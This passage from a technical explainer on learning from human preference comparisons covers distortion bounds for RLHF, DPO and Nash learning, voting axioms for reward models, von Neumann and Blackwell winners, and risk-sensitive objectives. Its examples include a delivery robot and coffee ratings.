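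D(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is close to k/2 when k is large. They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no allowed alternative beats on average.

| Method | Policy can move freely | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k for large k; at most D(k)² | Can grow exponentially with k |
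| NLHF | D(k) | D(k) |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D(k) | At least D(k) |

If people have a 1% chance of choosing their worst option over their best, k is about 4.6. NLHF then has a distortion of 2.34, and the upper bound on RLHF's distortion is about 5.5 if the policy can move freely.

#### Where the information disappears

The loss happens because the program passes each person's utility difference through the S-shaped link function before averaging over people. If the link function were a straight line, one could calculate the average utility difference exactly from the average choice rate. But at k = 10, a difference of 0.1 moves a person's choice rate 23 percentage points away from 50%, while a difference of 1 moves it only 50 points. D(k) is the slope of the curve at zero divided by the slope of the straight line between the curve's points at differences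 of 0 and 1. The NLHF proof replaces the curve with straight lines once, and the RLHF proof does so twice, which is why the RLHF upper bound contains a square.

No method can beat D(k) from single comparisons, because the losses can make the best option indistinguishable from the others. Let k be 10 again, and suppose that 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every pair then splits almost evenly, and a very slight adjustment to the 4.8% makes the split exactly even. The special option has about five times the average utility of any other, but the labels don't show which one it is.

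If each person makes several comparisons, a program could look for combinations of choices that tend to come from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that pairwise labels alone can't identify the mix of labeller types, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Rankings would reveal the 60% and 40% groups on each street in the earlier table, but they wouldn't distinguish the two streets, because the people on both have the same rankings.

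#### When RLHF does much worse

When there is a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF can fail badly even if it has learned which option is best. Suppose that k = 10 and 99.98% of people value answer X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1. The remaining 0.02% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. Z beats both X and Y almost every time, but Y beats Z about 2.5 times in 10,000, while X beats Z only about 2.2 times, because the 0.02% strongly prefer Y. If comparisons with Z vastly outnumber comparisons of X with Y, the fit gives Y a higher score than X.

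That mistake is harmless if the policy can produce Z. But if the starting model almost never produces Z, the limit may leave only X and Y as options. Training then leads to Y, and the average utility is about 500 times lower than with X. This extreme example requires labellers to see mostly answers that the starting model hardly ever gives, but developers often draw the answers from a model similar to the one they train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be if the two models match exactly.

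They also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair need not be sampled independently. They warn that Chatbot Arena's leaderboard may put the wrong language model first, because it fits the same statistical model to its votes and deliberately samples new and highly ranked language models more often.

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that dropping the separate reward model doesn't help because DPO still fits a difference in reward and doesn't account for whose preferences count.

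#### Separate policies for known groups

The company could do better than any single setting if it knew who can't lift a parcel. Carrying parcels in for those customers and leaving the other parcels outside gives an average utility of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, compared with 0.70 for Indoors everywhere. Overlapping groups are harder to handle because a customer in several groups can get only one policy. Learning separately for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each.

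*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes GLHF, a method for overlapping groups of users. It keeps one lottery over answers for each group, gives each user a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries, and updates all of them after she makes a comparison. With enough data, it guarantees a distortion of D(k) for every group at once, relative to the best single lottery for that group. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy can move far enough to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

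Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person. They looked at six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the gap came from NLHF serving particular groups worse than random choice did. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and they call the study exploratory. They also treated a given rating as meaning the same for everyone, which assumes an answer to the question about weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

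### Voting axioms

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms that don't involve measuring utility. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores must produce that ranking.

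When each option has its own score, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. On both streets in the earlier table, majorities rank Doorstep first, Indoors second and Hallway third, but Indoors gets the highest score.

Sometimes no majority ranking exists, even though everyone's preferences are transitive. Suppose a group is split evenly among the three rankings of meeting places held by the student's adviser. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, as the adviser's own choices did when pooled over different days. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this group's labels gives all three places the same score, although nobody is indifferent between any two of them and their average utilities could be far apart.

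Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently. Ge and colleagues study models whose score is a weighted sum of known features, and these can violate even Pareto optimality. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Eighty per cent of labellers put a weight of 1 on detail and 5 on warmth, while the others put −6 on detail and 5 on warmth. They compare every pair of three answers, whose detail and warmth are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). In each pair, 80% choose the more detailed answer. They also compare answers D and E. D is 0.04 warmer and 0.04 less detailed, and everyone prefers it. If all four pairs appear equally often, the best fit has a weight of 0.80 on detail and 0.30 on warmth, so it ranks E above D. This happens because D and E have such similar features that ranking them correctly hardly improves the fit.

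Ge and colleagues prove that a large family of loss functions, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss, fails both axioms when scores are weighted sums. The proof uses complete rankings from every voter, so more data wouldn't help. They design a rule that satisfies both axioms, based on the Copeland rule, which ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A follow-up, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), presents a learning algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model does.

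The Pareto failure is a clear fault, though a neural network that learns its own features may avoid it in some cases. Violating pairwise majority consistency is not always a fault, because following the majority on the first street means choosing Doorstep, which has about half the average utility of Indoors.

#### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic axioms. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per pair of answers. They prove that when every pair has exactly one label, the Bradley–Terry model satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires an answer that beats every other by majority to come first. With one label per pair, an answer's Borda count depends only on how many comparisons it wins. If the labels form a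 ranking, higher-ranked answers win more comparisons. An answer that wins all its comparisons has the most wins, so it comes first.

But the "majority" for each pair is now just the preference of whoever labeled it. On the first street, 60% prefer Doorstep to Indoors and 60% prefer it to Hallway. If a different random customer labels each pair, Doorstep wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. The scores will therefore match labels that often differ from the population's majority preference. The theorem also gives each answer its own score, while a neural network pools labels from similar prompts and so mixes different people's preferences again. For both reasons, the result is a rather weak explanation of RLHF's success.

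Pareto optimality still fails with one label per pair. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in the labels, all three get equal scores, although A beats B in every label for that pair. Xiao and colleagues consider this unavoidable when labels can form cycles.

They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair replace those labels with a single majority verdict before training. They call this Copeland RLHF because the scores then follow the Copeland rule. They prove that it satisfies Pareto optimality and all the majority axioms if every labeller has ranked all the answers. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, which discards even the limited information about strength of preference that pooled choice rates contain. On the first street, Copeland RLHF would choose Doorstep whether or not anyone had asked about Hallway.

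## Choosing an objective when the assumptions fail

When an assumption fails, a developer can often fix the problem and still maximise an average. Data on gambles or willingness to pay can show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, the state can be expanded to include the relevant history, and a learner based on prospect theory can allow for distorted probabilities. But no score can represent the preferences of a labeller whose choices are cyclic in every context, or of an owner who refuses any chance of a crash. The developer must then maximise something else, which requires new assumptions.

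### The von Neumann winner

Suppose labellers comparing three answers choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. If they compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.42, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.42. A program that maximises the average score would always give answer A, even though labellers usually choose C over A.

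Every answer loses to one of the others, so no single answer is a safe choice. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed looking for a von Neumann winner, a policy (usually a random one) that beats or ties every other policy. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy gives each answer. To win at least half of its comparisons with each answer, it needs:

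- against A: 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.6c ≥ 0.5
- against B: 0.9a + 0.5b + 0.4c ≥ 0.5
- against C: 0.4a + 0.6b + 0.5c ≥ 0.5

Since a + b + c = 1, these simplify to c ≥ 4b, 4a ≥ c and b ≥ a. Together they give 4a ≥ c ≥ 4b ≥ 4a, so b = a and c = 4a. The policy gives A and B with probability 1/6 each, and C with probability 2/3. C gets most of the weight because only B beats it, and B loses heavily to A.

A von Neumann winner exists for any table of win rates. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose answer wins the comparison gets the point. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees its player the value of the game, which must be one half because the game is the same for both players.

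If one answer beats every other by a majority, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) notes that duplicates don't affect it. If the options include five identical copies of C, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's wins over C count once for each copy, even though B loses to A 90% of the time. The von Neumann winner still gives A and B with probability 1/6 each and divides the remaining 2/3 among the copies of C.

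Small errors in the win rates can change the weights greatly. If C beat A only 51% of the time, the policy would give A about 20% of the time, but if C beat A 49% of the time, A would beat both rivals and the policy would always give A. Telling these cases apart takes thousands of comparisons. The mistake does little harm, because a policy that wrongly gives A every time loses to C only 51% of the time. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, credit Dudík and colleagues with a general proof that small errors in the win rates only slightly affect the policy's performance.

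This objective counts wins and ignores how much each win matters. On the street where 60% of customers slightly prefer Doorstep and the others can't lift a parcel, the von Neumann winner is Doorstep if choices are noiseless, even though Indoors has nearly twice the average utility. The distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues limit such losses only when choices are noisy. The objective makes most sense for pooled labels, where it finds a policy that no alternative could beat in a majority vote.

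### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies this idea to language models. A developer first trains a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often labellers will choose one over the other. It doesn't have to give either answer a score, so it can represent cycles. She then looks for the equilibrium of a game in which one policy π tries to maximise, and a rival π′ to minimise,

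P(π beats π′) − β · D(π) + β · D(π′),

where D measures how far each policy has moved from the starting model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same game for systems that act over many steps, with each policy proposing a trajectory.

The penalised game has a single equilibrium π*, at which both players use the same policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give a condition for it that amounts to

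π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(w(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and w(y) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from π*. RLHF has the same solution with the score r(y) in place of w(y). The difference is that w depends on the policy, so it changes during training. In the example, if the starting model gives each answer equally often and β is 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 39% of the time, B 13% and C 48%. Always giving C would beat this policy in 52.6% of comparisons, so the penalty weakens the guarantee.

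Developers usually look for the equilibrium by self-play. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the frequent winners more likely. If preferences are cyclic, the policy can cycle too. When it gives mostly A, the best reply is C; when it gives mostly C, the best reply is B; and when it gives mostly B, the best reply is A again. The average of all the policies from training can approach the equilibrium even if the latest one doesn't.

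To avoid this, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains each policy against a mixture of itself and the starting model. It proves that the final policy converges when the program can set every answer's probability separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies more realistic policies and finds that plain self-play may be unstable. It addresses this by embedding self-play in a proximal point method, which solves a series of easier games and keeps each new policy close to the last.

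A simpler method maximises the win rate against a fixed competitor, but the best answer then depends on the competitor. A does best against a competitor that gives the three answers equally often, winning 60% of the time, while C does best against one that always gives A.

The preference model will also contain errors. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) measure a policy's shortfall by how far its penalised result against the strongest rival falls below one half. For a preference model based on known features of each answer, they prove that the shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. This holds for a wide range of penalties, but with no penalty the bound falls only in proportion to the error.

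### Results with language models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tested whether allowing for cycles improves a trained model. Their preference model sets the log-odds of choosing y over y′ to

r(y) − r(y′) + c(y, y′),

where r is an ordinary score and c is a cyclic term that changes sign when the answers swap places. This can fit the example exactly. Give A, C and B scores of 0.60, 0 and −0.60, and add 1.00 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. The totals are 2.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which correspond to win rates of 90%, 60% and 60%.

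An earlier model used only a cyclic term. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of dimensions, such a model can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and beats the answers on the half-circle to one side of it. Answers that form a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no half-circle contains them all and no point can beat them all. Adding a separate score for each answer solves this, because a good enough answer can have a score that outweighs any cyclic term.

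On RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a program picks the best of four answers, the combined model did slightly better than either alternative.

| Underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | Cyclic term only (better version) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The gains are small. When Huang and colleagues removed individual components of the combined model, the change in its average ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.6, so a one-point difference is weak evidence of improvement. They emphasize the model's lead in the category that tests ties between equally good answers, which was 74.51% to 73.53% for the larger model. These percentages suggest that the category has 102 questions, so the lead would be one question.

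They then used the preference models to train other language models by self-play. Their full method uses only the scores in the first round and adds the cyclic term in later rounds. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model started with a win rate of 38.4% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Self-play with Bradley–Terry preferences raised the rate to 48.8%, and the full method raised it to 52.2%. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from a preference model that can't represent cycles, under which the von Neumann winner is just the answer with the highest score.

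The remaining 3.4 points could come from the cyclic term, the schedule or both. The judges were GPT models, so the result measures those models' preferences. Huang and colleagues report checks against human verdicts, but AI judges can favour irrelevant differences in style when they compare answers directly. The experiment used self-play throughout, so it can't show whether self-play is better than ordinary RLHF.

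### Linearity in the mixture

Nash learning drops the assumption that preferences are transitive but keeps part of expected utility theory. It calculates a random policy's win rate by averaging the win rates of the answers the policy might give. The policy's value against any fixed rival is therefore an expected value, with win rates in place of utilities.

Bhatia and colleagues object that people may not judge mixtures this way. In their example, 60% of people prefer a self-driving policy designed for comfort to one designed for speed. Averaging implies that an equal mixture of the two should win 45% of comparisons with the comfortable policy, but in the example a majority prefers the mixture to both. They explain that the comfortable policy is too slow and the fast one too uncomfortable, while the mixture is acceptable in both speed and comfort.

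This objection applies when people care about a policy as a whole, as the robot's owner does when she thinks about the chance of a crash. If labellers instead compare one answer from each policy, the average is correct by definition, because nobody judges the mixture itself.

Suppose the cautious owner compares finished runs and always prefers Fast to Slow and Slow to Crash. A route that gives Fast 51% of the time and Crash 49% of the time then beats the slow route in 51% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner takes it. With her noisier frequencies (73.1% for Fast over Slow and 98.2% for Slow over Crash), the von Neumann winner would still take the risky route at crash rates of up to 32%, although she wouldn't accept more than 5%. A developer worried about rare disasters should therefore not use win rates between finished runs as the objective.

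#### Several criteria and a target

Bhatia and colleagues propose asking about each criterion separately and assuming linearity only within each one. The developer also chooses a target set of win-rate combinations she considers acceptable. Their Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates come closest to the target set against the most difficult rival.

Suppose policy A beats B on comfort 70% of the time, and B beats A on speed 70% of the time. The target is to win at least 40% of comparisons on each criterion against either policy. Policy A fails because it wins only 30% against B on speed, and B fails because it wins only 30% against A on comfort. An even mixture of the two just meets the target, winning 40% on comfort and 60% on speed against A, and 60% on comfort and 40% on speed against B. If the 70% figures were 80%, no policy would meet the target, and the even mixture would come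 closest, falling short by five percentage points.

Maximising a weighted sum of the criteria is a special case of this method, and some Blackwell winners don't correspond to any set of weights. The method is therefore more flexible, but somebody has to list the criteria, choose the target and decide how to measure the distance from it. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of criteria and with the square of the number of policies.

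To test the method, the researchers had 50 people compare five driving policies overall and on five criteria, including speed, predictability and risk of collision. One policy, C, won overall and under all nine weightings they tried. They had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and these produced two random policies, R1 and R2. Another 41 people compared the random policies with the original five. Of these, 66% preferred R2 to C, but 71% preferred C to R1.

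The result for R2 has a one-sided p-value of 0.03. Because the researchers tested two random policies against C, a standard correction would require 0.025. R1's defeat shows that the outcome depends heavily on the target set. Each random policy also chose a new driving style every 18 time steps, so one ride of 80 steps could contain several styles. People may have liked the mix, which is itself a new way of driving. We can't tell from their answers how they would feel about a style picked at random and kept for the whole ride.

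#### Several utilities for one person

A person who can't rank some of her options may have several utility functions, and a developer might then maximise the lowest expected utility across them. This rule can still choose a risky option. For example, if the owner can't decide whether Slow is worth 0.85 or 0.95, with Fast at 1 and Crash at 0, the shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected utility of 0.9 either way. Slow's lowest value is 0.85, so the robot takes the shortcut.

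If we rescale both functions so that Slow is worth 1 and Crash 0, the owner's preferences don't change, but the shortcut is now worth 1.06 under one function and 0.95 under the other. Its lowest value is below 1, so the robot takes the slow route. The rule requires a common scale for the functions, which her choices don't provide. It would be safer to exclude only the options that are worse under all her functions and ask her about the rest.

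### Optimal policies without a reward

Colaço Carr and colleagues ask what a developer can still do if no reward represents the owner's preferences. They define a Direct Preference Process, which consists of the possible observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment that may respond to the whole history, and a preference relation over lotteries of trajectories. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the lottery from any other policy.

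Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with an artificial example, but the common-ratio problem also illustrates it. A person may plan to gamble on the 4,000 but want the certain 3,000 once she has passed the first draw. No policy is then optimal for her at both moments.

They also need consistency, which is half of the independence axiom. If L is at least as good as M, then mixing each with the same lottery, in the same proportion, must leave L's mixture at least as good as M's. Mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference but can't reverse it.

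Given completeness, transitivity and consistency over the lotteries that can occur, they prove that some optimal policy exists that never needs to randomise. They also give a way to recognise one. Write D(h) for the lottery that results from following the policy after history h, and D(h, a) for the lottery that results from taking action a first and then following the policy. The policy is optimal if

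D(h) ≽ D(h, a) for every history h that can occur and every action a.

In other words, changing a single action never helps. The proof works backwards from the end of the run. The policy takes the best last action after each history, then the best action before that, and so on. Consistency ensures that if the continuation after each possible observation is better, the whole lottery is at least as good. When the preferences come from a reward, the single-action condition becomes Bellman's optimality equations, on which most reinforcement learning relies.

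#### Unacceptable risk

Their main example is an owner who considers some event unacceptable. If the event is a crash, she ranks lotteries by

- the average of u, if the chance of a crash is zero;
- β · exp(chance of a crash), otherwise.

The number β must be negative and lower than every value of u. Any policy that can't crash then ranks above any policy that can, and policies that can crash rank higher the lower their risk. Colaço Carr and colleagues state only that β must be lower than every value of u, but a positive β would rank policies that can crash higher the more likely they are to do so.

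This owner prefers Fast to Slow. If both options begin with a 1% chance that the robot crashes, she finds them equally good, which violates independence but not consistency. Her preferences also violate continuity. No reward can represent them, but an optimal policy still exists.

She may not want this policy in a real yard. If every route has some risk, however tiny, only risk counts and speed doesn't matter, so leaving the robot in the depot would be better than any delivery. She might instead ignore risks below one in a million, but such a threshold violates consistency. For example, she might prefer a fast route with a risk just below the threshold to a slow route with none. Adding the same risk to both routes could push only the fast one over the threshold and reverse her preference.

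Another of their examples is a ranking of lotteries by one average, with a second average used only to break ties. The owner could first minimise the chance of a crash and then choose the fastest of the equally safe policies. Her preferences would satisfy independence but not continuity.

A reward with a very large penalty for crashing can often stand in for this rule. If a yard allows only finitely many deterministic policies, some finite penalty selects the same policies as the rule. That penalty still doesn't represent her preferences over all lotteries, and it may be too small for another yard where the routes differ less in risk.

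A robot that remembers only a summary of its history can act optimally only if, at each step, some action is best after every history with that summary. Colaço Carr and colleagues show when this is possible, but they don't provide a way to learn the preference relation. A developer who has only comparisons of finished runs must still ask the owner which risks she won't accept.

### Risk-sensitive objectives

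A developer who still uses a score but worries about bad results can replace the average score with a measure that gives those results more weight. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average score over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Because CVaR is also an average, it still requires the distances between scores to be meaningful.

Using CVaR can also count the same caution twice. The cautious owner's vNM utility of 0.95 for Slow already reflects her attitude to risk, and she accepts crash rates of up to 5%. If the robot maximised her average utility over the worst 10% of runs, a shortcut with crash rate p would be worth 1 − 10p, and the robot would refuse any crash rate above 0.5%.

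The measure is more useful when applied to strengths of preference, which leave out some of her caution. On that scale, Slow is worth 0.8, and averaging over the worst 25% of runs reproduces her indifference at a 5% crash rate. But the developer needed that gamble to find the 25% figure, and would need other gambles to check it.

Horwitz and colleagues add a risk measure to Nash learning and call the result a risk-sensitive preference game. Suppose one answer wins 55% of comparisons against every answer a rival might give, while another wins 90% against half of the rival's answers and 20% against the other half. Both win 55% on average, but over the worst quarter of the rival's answers, the first still wins 55% and the second only 20%. Training on the risk-adjusted win rate favours answers that do reasonably well against everything. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with a single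 model can still find the equilibrium, provided the divergence penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion that the risk measure introduces.

The main version of the method protects against the rival's strongest answers but still takes a plain average over the policy's own answers, so a policy that gives a disastrous answer one time in a thousand loses only about a thousandth of its value. Horwitz and colleagues also describe measures of risk across prompts and groups of labellers, but none of these measures records which gambles a labeller would accept.

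They tested the method on a data set of helpful and harmful answers. A model won a comparison only if an AI judge preferred its answer and a separate program rated the answer safer. On the worst 12.5% of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1% of the time, and a comparable model that maximised the plain average won 27.1%. Each figure has a reported spread of about 10 points, and the worst 12.5% is about a dozen prompts.

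On the worst quarter of prompts, averaged over four kinds of prompt, the five risk-sensitive models, each with a different risk setting, improved on the ordinary one by 5.0, 2.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 points. The method may make a model's performance more even across prompts, but a developer would need to test the best setting on new prompts to confirm its gain.

### Failures, repairs and costs

Several repairs can often fix the same failure. Trying other data first usually takes the least effort, since a new objective may need those data anyway.

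| Failure | Sign in the data | Possible repairs | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distances between scores are wrong | Standard gambles or choices between whole models contradict the scores | Other data: gambles, choices across prompts, willingness to pay. Other objective: pick the best of several certain answers | Harder questions; payments assume that money has a constant value |
| Noise differs between pairs | Another link function changes the decision; obvious but trivial differences get large scores | Other data: repeated pairs, gambles. Other choice model: noise that varies with difficulty | Many more labels; more quantities to estimate |
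| Utility depends on earlier events | The best continuation, or the risk the owner accepts on it, changes with the history | Larger state; variable discounts; one score for the whole run | More states to learn; the policy needs the record too |
| Labellers judge segments by an unknown criterion | Choices depend on where a segment ends or on luck | Other data: complete runs. Other choice model: regret or bootstrapped return | Slower labelling; values to estimate as well as rewards |
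| Preferences form cycles | When one labeller compares the same pairs many times, her majority choices form a cycle that chance is unlikely to explain | Larger state: record the context. Other objective: von Neumann winner | Random answers; strength of preference and rare disasters count for little |
| The labeller can't rank some options | A slight improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice | Other data: an "incomparable" answer. Other objective: separate criteria with a target set | Somebody must choose the criteria and the target |
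| The owner accepts no risk of some outcome | She refuses the gamble at every risk offered | Other objective: least risk first, with other aims to break ties | Tiny differences in risk can override everything else |
| Choices violate independence | Adding the same risk to both options reverses the choice | Other data: ask again after explaining the conflict. Other choice model: prospect theory. Other objective: a risk function | Somebody must decide which choices are mistakes; the robot may abandon its own plan |
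| Labellers disagree | Individuals repeat their answers, but groups give opposite ones | Other data: identities and strengths of preference. Other objective: a policy for each group, or Nash learning | Less privacy; fewer labels per group; a judgement about whose preferences count for how much |
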